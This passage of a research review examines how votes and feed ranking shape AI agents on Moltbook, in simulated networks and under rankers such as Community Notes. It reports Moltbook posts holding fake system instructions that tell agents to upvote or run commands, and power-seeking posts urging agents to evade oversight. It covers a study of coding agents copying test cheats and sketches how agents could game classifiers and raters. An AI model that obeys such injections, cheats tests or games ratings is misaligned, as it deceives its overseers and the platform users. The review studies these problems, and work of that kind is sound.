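| All posts | 3,156,630 | 19,340 | 163 |
| All comments | 851,483 | 1,084 | 786 |

The ten authors wrote roughly 276,000 items and earned about 0.29 upvotes per item, as estimated from their shares of harmful content. That is between the averages of 2.40 for posts and 0.13 for comments, so whether they did well or badly depends on how many of their items were comments, which the paper doesn't report. One of them, whose output was 99% harmful, received 165 of the 218 downvotes. These figures support the claim that voting doesn't stop harmful authors, but they don't show that voting encourages them.

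The labels are uncertain too. 10a Labs classified 18.3% of posts as harmful, and manipulative rhetoric was the largest harmful category in both studies. 10a Labs warns that its manipulative rhetoric category may be too broad. Only 1.5% of posts were outright malicious, such as attempts to steal passwords or run commands on an owner's computer.

Some of the popular content was harmless. Moltbook's instructions suggested topics, such as something the agent had helped its human with that day. According to Li, posts that followed these suggestions averaged 38.2 upvotes, compared with 7.7 for the rest. 10a Labs grouped widely discussed posts by topic and found that those about consciousness and subjective experience averaged 101 upvotes, while those about managing long-term memory averaged 27. An owner who wanted votes would have had good reason to make an agent write about its inner life, and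 the resulting posts can be strange without being dangerous.

### Karma farming

Karma farming means collecting votes for their own sake, for example by trading them or by tricking others into giving them. 10a Labs found that two accounts published 5,295 posts offering "Karma for Karma", nearly 5,000 of them in a single minute. The same accounts posted another 1,884 messages that looked like friendly greetings but contained fake system instructions to upvote and follow. A separate post, "URGENT: Execute these 3 upvotes right now", supplied commands that would use the reader's access key.

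The fake instructions are clearly manipulative, since they serve the sender, hide what they are and are meant to bypass the reader's judgement. They are weaker evidence that agents learn to seek growth, because 10a Labs thinks one person probably controlled both accounts, and the posts date from 31 January, before Moltbook introduced a test to keep people out. Karma was the second most common topic among posts with more than 50 comments, but many of those posts criticised the karma system and its leaderboard.

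An agent benefits from seeking a larger audience if the audience it wins today brings more reactions later. This seems to be true on Moltbook, because an author's karma is the best predictor of whether a post gets any reaction, ahead of follower count and post length. Posts by authors with more than 1,000 karma got a reaction 96% of the time. However, an agent would need to plan ahead to exploit this, or an owner would need to keep the agents whose audiences grew fastest.

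The leading accounts don't appear to have earned their karma by posting well. The top account in *Form Without Function* had 235,000 karma and four posts. Even if each post had matched the most upvoted one in the dataset, the four would have earned about 31,000. The rest would have had to come from comments, which rarely get votes, or from something other than voting. The paper concludes that the site or someone else assigned karma to such accounts. *MoltNet* includes accounts with up to 14.6 million karma, more than three times all the upvotes in the later dataset. Studies of whether karma changes agents need to account for the possibility that much of it didn't come from real votes.

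### Posts that seek power

PropensityLabs' *Power Seeking Agents Are Winning on MoltBook* used a language model to look for power-seeking in the 1,000 most upvoted posts of the first few days. It counted only proposals or actions to gain influence on Moltbook itself, and flagged 93 posts by 65 authors:

| Type of power-seeking | Posts |
|---|---|
| Changing the site's rules to give agents more authority | 55 |
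| Seeking resources, such as karma, moderator rights or access to the site's systems | 16 |
| Reducing human oversight | 8 |
| Protecting the account from bans or deletion | 7 |
| Hiding communication from people | 7 |

Only the second type includes growth-seeking, so at most 16 of the 1,000 posts were about accumulating karma. One account, Senator_Tommy, wrote 23% of the flagged posts and promoted a "Coalition" of agents that would coordinate without human oversight.

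These 65 authors, 0.52% of all agents, reportedly received 64% of the site's upvotes. The sample inflates this share because everyone in it had written at least one of the site's most popular posts. Upvotes are also concentrated among authors in general. *Form Without Function* reports that the top 1% hold 43.5% of them. A fair comparison would also require the rate of power-seeking in less popular posts. If that rate were also 9.3%, power-seeking would have no link to popularity.

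Within the sample, flagged posts had about 1.5 times as many upvotes as the others. If that figure compares averages, the 93 flagged posts held only about 13% of the sample's upvotes. In that case, most of the 64% must have gone to other posts by the same authors, which the language model hadn't flagged or hadn't seen. The inflated scores of early February show how much a few posts can distort such a share, but it's unclear whether those scores affected this sample.

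PropensityLabs also tested whether agents that had encountered power-seeking posts later wrote their own, and found no sign of it. This is one of the few direct tests of whether popular behaviour spreads on Moltbook. The result is preliminary, and PropensityLabs's post gives no details of the method, but it counts against the idea that other agents were learning to seek power because of upvotes.

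### The people behind the accounts

An exposed database in Moltbook's early days let people pose as agents by posting under any agent's name. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that researchers traced one dramatic post to a person who had done this. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents.

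*Form Without Function*, by contrast, reports that almost all of the 106,916 linked X accounts controlled a single agent each. But 71% of those accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description, so one person could have created many of them. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or identical posts, among 13.7% of agents.

Li tried to separate autonomous agents from those that people were prompting. An agent on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person intervenes at irregular times. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their mean. A result below 0.5 meant the agent was probably autonomous, and one above 1 meant a person was probably involved. By this measure, 15% of the agents were autonomous and 55% were under human influence.

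Li then looked for the first appearance of six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness, a lobster religion and hostility to humans. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Li attributes four to people and one to the site's own suggestions, and calls the sixth mixed. If owners wrote or prompted these posts, the posts' popularity is weak evidence of what agents do to gain votes.

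However, irregular posting doesn't prove human involvement. In *Form Without Function*, 99 of the 100 most active agents were irregular because they posted in rapid bursts, often less than a second apart, which suggests they were scripted. Li's main check is also inconsistent. After a security breach forced Moltbook offline for 44 hours, owners had to reconnect their agents, and Li reports that 88% of the accounts that returned in the first six hours were irregular posters. But elsewhere, Li's paper says that regular agents resumed before human operators did because they needed no manual work. These claims contradict each other, so the 55% figure is best treated as a rough guess.

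### What changed agents' behaviour faster

Moltbook's operators changed the instructions several times, and *Form Without Function* compares the days before and after each change:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on accounts in their first 24 hours (8 February) | 32.9 actions on the first day | 4.0 |
| Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main forum (14 February) | 24,055 such posts a day | 4,167 |
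| Advice not to post just because time has passed (about 1 March) | 33,868 posts a day | 17,616 |
| Instruction to upvote anything the agent enjoys (about 1 March) | 4.4% of comments upvoted | 4.8% |

These comparisons also have no control group, and other things were changing on the site. For example, the ban cut cryptocurrency's share of the main forum only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because the total number of posts was also falling. But the drop in first-day activity was large and sudden, and limits on new accounts are an obvious cause. No comparable change followed upvotes, which suggests that the text an agent receives at each visit matters more than the score of its last post.

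An operator could also introduce engagement incentives through an agent's checklist, by adding an instruction to study the day's top posts and write something that would get more upvotes. Upvotes would then start to shape the agent's behaviour without any retraining.

### Less anger than on Reddit

*MoltNet* used a language model to label emotions on Moltbook and Reddit, and found more joy and trust in the agents' writing and more anger in people's, especially in comments. Posts on the two sites contained personal attacks about equally often, but agents' comments contained far fewer than people's. If votes among agents worked like those on X, one might instead expect hostile posts to spread.

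Hostility clustered within threads. When a post attacked another agent, 13.7% of the comments under it were also hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. A contentious topic could have provoked both the post and the comments, so this isn't firm evidence that one hostile message leads to the next.

Zhang and colleagues found that average sentiment fell from 0.62 to about 0.10 within 48 hours as newcomers arrived at the end of January. They compare this to the decline of early internet forums when many new users joined. Upvotes could have contributed, but the spam floods of 31 January are at least as plausible a cause.

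The agents are probably polite because their language models were trained to give agreeable answers. *Form Without Function* found the same ingratiating tone before and after every change to the site's instructions. If training is the cause, Moltbook's upvotes never had a fair chance to make the agents post outrage, because the models had already learned to please a different audience.

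## Simulated social networks with and without engagement ranking

On Moltbook, the votes, the feed, the site's instructions and the human owners all affected the agents at once, so it is hard to tell how the agents would have behaved without upvotes. Simulations let researchers compare agents' behavior with and without engagement ranking. Researchers put language models with invented personalities on a small artificial platform, let them interact, then change the feed and run the simulation again. If a harm remains without engagement ranking, the ranking isn't necessary for it, at least in that simulation.

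### A platform with 500 simulated users

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a platform with 500 users, all played by GPT-4o-mini. They took each user's age, income, religion, party and other traits from a large survey of US voters, and had a language model add a job and hobbies. At each of the 10,000 steps in a run, the program picks a random user, who can post about a news headline, repost something or follow someone. GPT-4o-mini makes these choices based on the user's biography and some recent posts or headlines.

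The researchers measured three harms that critics often blame on social media. For partisan separation they used the E–I index:

(E − I) / (E + I)

where E is the number of follows between political groups and I is the number within them. The average over five runs was −0.84, which means that about 92% of follows stayed within a group.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one user has nearly everything. It was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. A tenth of the posts received 90% of all reposts.

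Strongly partisan users had only slightly more influence than moderate ones. Partisanship had a correlation of 0.11 with followers and 0.09 with reposts, so it accounted for about 1% of the differences between users in each measure. In one of the five runs, the correlation with followers was only 0.01.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that all three harms can arise without recommendation algorithms, but their basic feed contained a simple one. Five of the ten posts in each timeline came from accounts the user followed, and the program chose the other five from strangers' posts, favouring those with many reposts. The researchers also ran the simulation without that preference, which is a better test of their conclusion.

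### Six changes to the platform

The researchers tried six changes, each in a more extreme form than a real company would probably adopt. Changes to the ranking affected only the five posts from strangers. The table shows the follower count of the most followed user and the repost count of the most reposted post, averaged over five runs.

| Change | Most followers | Most reposts | Effect on the three harms |
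|---|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | 243 | |
| Chronological order | 56 | 57 | Much less inequality, but a stronger link between partisanship and influence |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | 121 | Somewhat less inequality |
| Favour posts from the other party | 188 | 181 | Very little |
| Favour empathetic and reasoned posts | 168 | 180 | Weaker link between partisanship and influence, slightly less separation, slightly more inequality |
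| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | 169 | Very little |
| Hide biographies | 192 | 200 | Very little |

When posts appeared in chronological order, the Gini coefficient fell to 0.51 for followers and 0.73 for reposts, although the average number of followers stayed the same. A post's existing popularity no longer helped it reach more strangers. But users still followed people on their own side as much as before. In this simulation, engagement ranking caused much of the inequality but wasn't needed for partisan separation.

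Larooij and Törnberg suggest that reposts create the separation. When a user reposts someone, the user's followers see that person's post and may start following them. If users mostly repost people they agree with, the network sorts itself by party even without ranking. The chronological feed still showed some engagement signals, because the researchers hid follower and repost counts only in a separate test.

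The stronger link between partisanship and influence under the chronological feed is harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that extreme posts stand out more when there is no ranking. They measured who gained followers and reposts, not how much extreme content people wrote or saw, and the change could come partly from the statistic itself. The correlation between partisanship and followers is

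r = b × (spread of partisanship) / (spread of follower counts)

where b is the number of extra followers that go with each extra point of partisanship. Suppose the standard deviation of follower counts falls from 20 to 8 because the feed no longer produces a few stars. If b stays the same, r rises from 0.11 to about 0.28, even though partisan users have gained no followers. Those standard deviations are invented, but the fall in the top follower count from 203 to 56 suggests that the spread did shrink a lot.

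*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a mathematical model in which personalised ranking by engagement can drive audiences apart and towards more extreme content. This result and the study's can both be true, though they seem to disagree, because a ranking can worsen polarisation that would also occur without it.

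### Recommendations that ignore likes

*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a network of 100 agents discussing remote work. Each agent has an opinion between −1 and 1 and a level of stubbornness. At each of 200 steps, one agent writes a post, its connections read it, and a language model chooses each reader's new opinion. The agents can't like or share posts.

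Some runs had no recommendations. In others, a program either added 200 connections at the start or showed each post to four extra readers. One version of the program favoured people with shared connections, and another favoured people who were close to each other in the network and had similar opinions. The study therefore tests recommendation by similarity rather than by engagement.

Even without recommendations, moderate opinions became rarer, and the variance of opinions ended at 0.64. Recommendations raised the variance by between 0.05 and 0.12, but they also led agents to read more posts, which gave them more chances to change their minds. When the researchers stopped each run at the same number of readings as the baseline, the increase shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. That is modest compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.15.

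Some of the drift came from the language models' own tendencies. After reading a more moderate post from their own side, agents became more extreme in 18 to 23% of cases, depending on the model. After reading a post from the other side, they moved further away from it in 27 to 40% of cases. People sometimes react like this too, but the simulation can't show how often.

Rudeness made posts less persuasive. When the researchers added a dismissive sentence to a post, opponents moved towards the author's view by an average of 0.06 instead of 0.23. An agent rewarded for changing minds would have had little reason to insult these readers, but one rewarded for replies might have.

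### Do agents follow the like count?

Agents may also respond to visible like counts, however the feed is ordered. In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated a day on the Chinese platform Weibo with 558 agents, all run by the small model Qwen-8B. The agents' profiles and connections came from real users. Each agent could read, like, repost or quote posts, and saw how many likes and reshares each post already had.

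Popular posts were far more likely to get a reaction. In the study's statistical model, one extra unit of popularity on a logarithmic scale multiplied the odds of a reaction by about 102. In the shortest feed, that would raise the chance of a reaction from about 6% to 86%.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the like count. Nobody assigned the likes at random, so an appealing post could attract likes early and keep attracting them even if the agents ignored the count. The 2013 experiment on human users, which assigned upvotes at random, found a much smaller effect.

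Peng and colleagues deliberately varied the length of the feed and a line in the prompt about how users normally respond. Agents were generally less likely to react to a post in a longer feed. Without the line in the prompt, likes made up 4 to 10% of their actions. When agents read that most responses were likes, likes made up 15 to 25%. When they read that reposting was normal, reposts rose from under 0.2% to between 1.6 and 5.5%. These results are better evidence than the before-and-after comparisons on Moltbook that a few words of instruction can change what agents do.

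In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) tested a feed sorted by likes. In each trial, 12 agents wrote posts about a proposal, such as labelling AI-generated content, and voted on each other's posts for six rounds. Half the agents began in favour and half against. Some groups saw only the topic, while others also saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by likes.

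The feed made the agents' final posts slightly more alike in wording. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the increase was 0.008 for four small models and 0.011 for three larger ones. The feed's effect on opinions was less consistent. In each trial, the researchers measured the share of the six agents on one side who still held their position at the end. The feed lowered that share by 3.9 percentage points for the small models, or about one agent in every four trials, and most of the drop came from a single model. For the larger models, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

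The agents without the feed saw no posts by others, so the experiment can't separate the effect of ranking from the effect of reading other agents' posts. Usman and Williamson recommend adding a group with an unranked feed.

Agents also seem to need less social pressure than people do to adopt a choice. In a study published in *npj Complexity* in November 2026, Mingmin Feng, Eric Hitz and colleagues compared five language models with 277 people who had answered questions about energy policy and 284 who had considered switching to a new messaging app. The questions included how many others had already chosen each option. The models generally needed fewer people to have chosen an option before they chose it too, according to a Russian newspaper article, Век's *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026). The researchers then calculated how a choice would spread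 through 18 real friendship networks of US teenagers. The choice spread further when agents made up more of the network, but the researchers didn't test this on a live platform.

Language models also conform to a majority in simpler tests. They can compare the lengths of lines almost perfectly on their own, but often give a wrong answer when told that a group chose it. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* reports that they conform more when the group is described as "scientists" or "judges" than as "kids" or "chatbots". *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* found that weak hints have a slight effect on people's choices and a larger one on models' choices, for better or worse. A network of agents might therefore exaggerate a post's early lead more than a network of people would.

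### Fact-checking in MOSAIC

In *MOSAIC*, Liu, Le and colleagues (2025) studied false news among agents that like, share and comment. Each run starts with 50 agents and adds at most two more at each of 40 steps. About one news post in ten is false. In some runs, an independent language model checks popular posts and removes those it confidently judges to be false. In others, the agents write and rate notes on misleading posts, much like X's Community Notes. Another version combines the two methods.

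Liu and colleagues report that fact-checking reduced the spread of misinformation and increased engagement. Their counts support the engagement claim better than the misinformation claim. The table gives the total likes, shares and comments on false posts, followed by the percentage of all reactions that went to false posts.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fact-checking | 149 (2.3%) | 12 (3.4%) | 38 (3.3%) |
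| Independent checker | 736 (4.8%) | 374 (5.1%) | 349 (2.5%) |
| Community notes | 125 (1.3%) | 35 (3.0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Hybrid | 395 (2.9%) | 249 (3.4%) | 12 (0.1%) |

In most runs with fact-checking, false posts drew more reactions than before, because the agents reacted more to everything. With GPT-4o and the independent checker, reactions to true posts rose from 346 to 6,939. Only community notes reduced the percentage for all three models.

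It is also unclear why engagement rose. In the Claude run, reactions to true posts rose twelvefold even though the independent checker correctly identified none of the false posts, so removing false news can't explain the increase. Liu and colleagues suspect that agents avoid posts they aren't sure are true. If so, a prompt that mentions fact-checking might encourage agents to react even if the checker doesn't work. The increase could also be due to chance differences between runs.

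Even without fact-checking, false posts received only 2 to 3% of reactions, though they made up a tenth of posts. Studies of human networks have found that false news spreads faster than true news. Liu and colleagues think safety training may explain the difference, because it discourages the models from passing on doubtful claims.

### Cheating that spreads between coding agents

Agents can also copy dishonest ways of getting a good score. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test what agents do after seeing another agent cheat successfully on programming tasks. The experiments involved no likes or audience, so they don't directly test the effects of social media engagement.

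Each task includes a faulty test that no correct program can pass. An agent can honestly fail the test or report the fault, or it can cheat by breaking an explicit rule, for example by writing code that returns the wrong answer the test expects. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check usually labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise.

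Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat get accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. For the older model GPT-4.1, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and three raised it to 94%.

Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Agents may have learned from the record how to cheat, as well as taking it as a sign that cheating was allowed.

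Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Of the planted agents, one always cheated and 64 stayed honest. None of the code carried an "accepted" label. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds.

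None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so which model copies more may depend on the setting.

### What simulated users can show

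Simulated users may not behave like real people. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, reports that simulated social media discussions often drift towards consensus instead of the conflict common on real platforms, but Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues' agents drifted apart. A 2025 study by Serina Chang and others, which Liu and colleagues cite, found that language models overestimate how much people connect with those who share their politics. This bias could have inflated the partisan separation in Larooij and Törnberg's network, with or without the ranking.

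Technical settings can also change the measured effect of recommendations. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) compared chronological timelines with recommended ones. Recommendations made agents more active, but a limit on actions per step partly hid the effect. The effect also varied by model and was weaker under settings meant to make the agents more realistic, so someone who ran only one version could easily have missed it.

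Comparisons with real people give mixed results. Liu and colleagues built an agent from each of 204 people's survey answers and showed the people and the agents the same 30 posts. The average post received:

| | Likes | Shares | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| From people | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| From agents | 3.6 | 0.8 | 5.1 |

The researchers say the agents closely mirrored people, partly because they found no statistically significant differences in likes and comments. But a test on 30 posts can miss real differences, and the agents shared posts only half as often as people did, which matters in a simulation of how news spreads.

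A larger study, *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), had more success. It used 13,835 agents to test three ways to increase engagement with verified news. Moving news up the feed worked best. The researchers compared the effects of another method, adding news posts, with those in an experiment on people. The effects went in the same direction and were similar in size after an adjustment for dose. Even if simulations can't predict the exact size of an effect, they may therefore help researchers choose which change to test on people.

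These simulations give more direct evidence about AI agents than about people. Language models are the users on a site like Moltbook, so simulating it doesn't require assuming that they behave like people. It does require models and instructions similar to those on the site. Most of these studies used small or older models, and Vaid's results show how much the choice of model can matter.

Unlike El and Zou's work, none of these simulations trained agents to collect likes. They test how agents with fixed weights respond to a ranking, to like counts or to other agents' behaviour. To show whether engagement ranking changes what agents learn, researchers would need to train copies of the same model in two networks, one with the ranking and one without, and compare the posts they write afterwards.

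## Replacing engagement as the signal

Changing the ranking rule is easy on a simulated platform. On live platforms, companies and researchers have tried ranking posts by survey answers, by agreement between opposing groups and by the tone of the text. AI agents already write for one such system, Community Notes on X.

### Asking viewers about their interests

Milli and colleagues had each person rate about 20 tweets so they could build feeds from the ones people said they wanted. A platform can't ask about every post, so it has to predict most of the answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company predicts them for Facebook's short videos.

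Each day Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks viewers how well the video they just watched matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. It converts the answers into yes or no, and trains a small model to predict them from the main ranking model's predictions and other data about the viewer and the video. The predicted probability that the viewer would be satisfied becomes another term in the ranking formula. Videos with a high probability get a modest boost, and those with a low one move down.

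When Meta's earlier rules marked a video as matching a viewer's interests, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this precision to 63.2% and found 66.1% of the true matches, up from 45.4%. In a live test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports that more people kept using the product.

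The survey therefore supplements engagement and doesn't replace it. Because ratings and engagement rose together, the test can't show which one Meta would favour if they conflicted.

Survey answers are also a proxy. A viewer fascinated by vaccine conspiracies can honestly give a false video a 5, and someone who answers right after watching can't report regret that comes later. The survey has no baseline like the one in the preference-shift penalties proposed for recommenders, so a feed that has changed people's interests still gets credit for matching the new ones.

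Meta calls the survey data "extremely sparse" and wants to reduce bias in who gets the question and who answers it. Because the data is sparse, nearly all the scores come from the model, which is wrong about more than a third of the videos it marks as a match. An AI agent could game the system by posting many videos and tracking their reach to learn what the model overrates, without pleasing more viewers. It could also ask viewers to choose 5 if a survey appears.

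### Approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking rewards posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. According to Ovadya and Thorburn's *Bridging Systems*, the aim is mutual understanding across divides, without making everyone believe the same things. A policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center argues that such a ranking would also change which politicians, journalists and entertainers succeed.

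Suppose 150 bus passengers and 50 car drivers usually disagree about transport. One post accuses the council of hating passengers, and another explains the new timetable.

| | Likes from passengers | Likes from drivers | Total likes | Average of the two approval rates | Lower of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accusation | 120 (80%) | 2 (4%) | 122 | 42% | 4% |
| Timetable | 75 (50%) | 25 (50%) | 100 | 50% | 50% |

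The accusation wins on total likes because passengers outnumber drivers. The timetable wins under both bridging rules, which give the two groups equal weight.

Community Notes uses a more elaborate version. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate them, and a program decides which notes the public sees. Nobody tells the program which side a rater is on. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at its core, which predicts user u's rating of note n as

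r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is this user's tendency to do so. The product f_u · f_n measures how well the user's viewpoint fits the note's. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score.

In the transport example, let f_u be 1 for passengers and −1 for drivers, and let i_u be 0 for everyone. The accusation then has μ + i_n = 0.42 and f_n = 0.38, which gives predicted ratings of 0.80 from passengers and 0.04 from drivers. The timetable has μ + i_n = 0.50 and f_n = 0, so its helpfulness score is 0.08 higher than the accusation's.

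In this simplified version, a post that pleased every passenger but only 10% of drivers would score 0.55 and outscore the timetable. The real program attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint, which makes it harder for one-sided notes to score well. But *Needs More Ratings* (2026) points out that nobody has formally described what this kind of ranking guarantees, so researchers have to test it to find out.

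Fake accounts are an obvious way to attack it. Suppose someone created accounts that rated past posts as drivers do, then used them to like the accusation but not the timetable. It would take seven such accounts to reverse the order under the average rule and 24 under the stricter rule. The smaller group takes fewer fake accounts to infiltrate. *Needs More Ratings* cites evidence that accounts can manipulate the real algorithm by faking agreement across party lines, and simulations in which a coordinated 5 to 20% of raters suppressed helpful notes they targeted.

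A milder problem is that harmless posts rank highly. If 60% of both groups liked a photo of a puppy, it would come first under both bridging rules. Milli, Thorburn and colleagues explored this in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, using 70 million web links that people had shared on Facebook. A simple bridging formula favoured links from better-quality sites, but it could also push down links about controversial subjects. Comparing posts only with others on the same topic might help.

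### AI agents that write for both sides

X has let AI agents propose notes since September 2025, although only people can rate them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe how the reward works. An agent's daily quota of notes depends on its hit rate:

(helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes counted

Notes that reach neither verdict count only in the denominator, and only once they have ten ratings. An agent with a hit rate of 10% can write 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20% can write the maximum of 500. If every note counted, the first agent would gain a net 5 helpful notes a day and the second 100. Doubling the hit rate would thus increase the net gain twentyfold, which gives the agent a strong incentive to win approval.

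X's own agent, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes shown to the public in June 2026. It drafts up to three notes with each of two language models, one of them trained on Community Notes data, and uses a third model to choose the most promising. Other models reject weak notes before submission, and another deletes submitted notes that are doing badly. The agent's notes received only 22% of all ratings, so it uses relatively little of the volunteers' time.

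Li and colleagues warned of "helpfulness hacking" before X admitted the first agent. An agent trained to earn high scores may learn to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but aren't accurate. It may also settle on a bland style that offends nobody. The Community Writer uses a model to predict which posts are likely to receive a helpful note. This saves raters' time, but an agent that relies on it may avoid posts the two sides can't agree on, including some that badly need context.

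There is some evidence that helpful notes are accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined were entirely accurate. But the study doesn't cover the AI agents, and the link between ratings and accuracy could weaken as the agents get better at earning good ratings.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports that raters found 13.07% of the notes by another team's agent helpful, compared with 18.02% of people's. They also found a smaller share of the agent's notes unhelpful (1.12% compared with 4.13%). That would fit a cautious, inoffensive style, but the agent's notes also arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which makes either verdict less likely.

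### Moving hostile posts down the feed

A ranking program can also judge a post by its text and ignore who liked it. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025, *Science*) reports an experiment that used this method to move hostile political posts up or down on X.

Their 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a language model to check each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for political violence, hostility to the other party and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile and made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the intervention.

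The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans in the United States. After three days with their normal feed, some had a week with hostile posts pushed down, which cut their exposure by 91% compared with a control group. Others saw 23% more such posts than their own control group. Participants rated the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) before and after:

| | Change in warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
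|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Each change is about as large as the average trend in the United States over three years. The intervals nearly reach zero, but the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, so chance is a less likely explanation.

The experiment took place during a heated election, and only people who used X in a desktop browser and saw at least some political posts could join. Daniel Gayo Avello of the University of Oviedo told Science Media Centre Spain that people willing to install the extension may differ from the general population. The psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello pointed out in Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* that the effect could also fade or build up over time.

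An agent could stay under the threshold by expressing three of the eight attitudes in each post instead of four. It could also put an insult in a picture, since the model reads only text. The judge that filtered Williams and colleagues' training data had a similar weakness, because the chatbot learned from the milder harm the judge let through.

### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was a competition to design social media feeds that might reduce hostility between political parties. Its organisers tested three winning entries and two designs of their own on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 9,386 people. Its index of polarisation combines feelings towards the two parties with willingness to be friends with the other party's supporters.

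| Ranker | What it did | Change in polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Not significant |
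| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties' voters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources | −0.044 |
| All five together | | −0.027 |

Diverse Approval is the ranker closest to bridging as Community Notes uses it, but it relied on a language model to guess what the average Republican and Democrat would approve of, rather than on real votes. It had no clear effect on polarisation. The two rankers with "bridging" in their names scored a post's style rather than whether both sides approved of it.

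These effects are very small. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 points in Piccardi's experiment, but that figure measures only warmth towards the other party, while part of the 1.5 points came from people feeling cooler towards their own. The researchers also tested ten main outcomes, so one result at the usual 5% threshold could be due to chance, although the effect was in the same direction for all five rankers.

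Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 standard deviations), mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. On its blog, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge suggests that this may be because the team did little testing with users beforehand, or because reading more about the other side is "kind of a downer". The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

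A test on Bluesky had a more encouraging result for users. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), published in *Nature*, randomly assigned 2,000 people to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) summarises the results. Compared with a chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The third feed limited the reach of people who post constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear and favoured constructive ones. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did.

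Someone running AI agents could get around a limit on constant posting by spreading the same posts over many accounts. An agent could also satisfy a classifier that looks for curiosity and compassion by opening a false story with a sympathetic question. These experiments, like the earlier feed experiments, gave writers no reason to adapt, so they would not have revealed such tricks. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would have a larger effect, partly because journalists and politicians would write more constructively to gain reach. But some writers, human or AI, would probably learn to sound constructive without being constructive.

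### Time, advertising and revenue

Platforms earn money by showing advertisements, so a calmer feed that people use less is expensive. The experiments disagree about how often this happens:

| Change to the feed | Effect on use |
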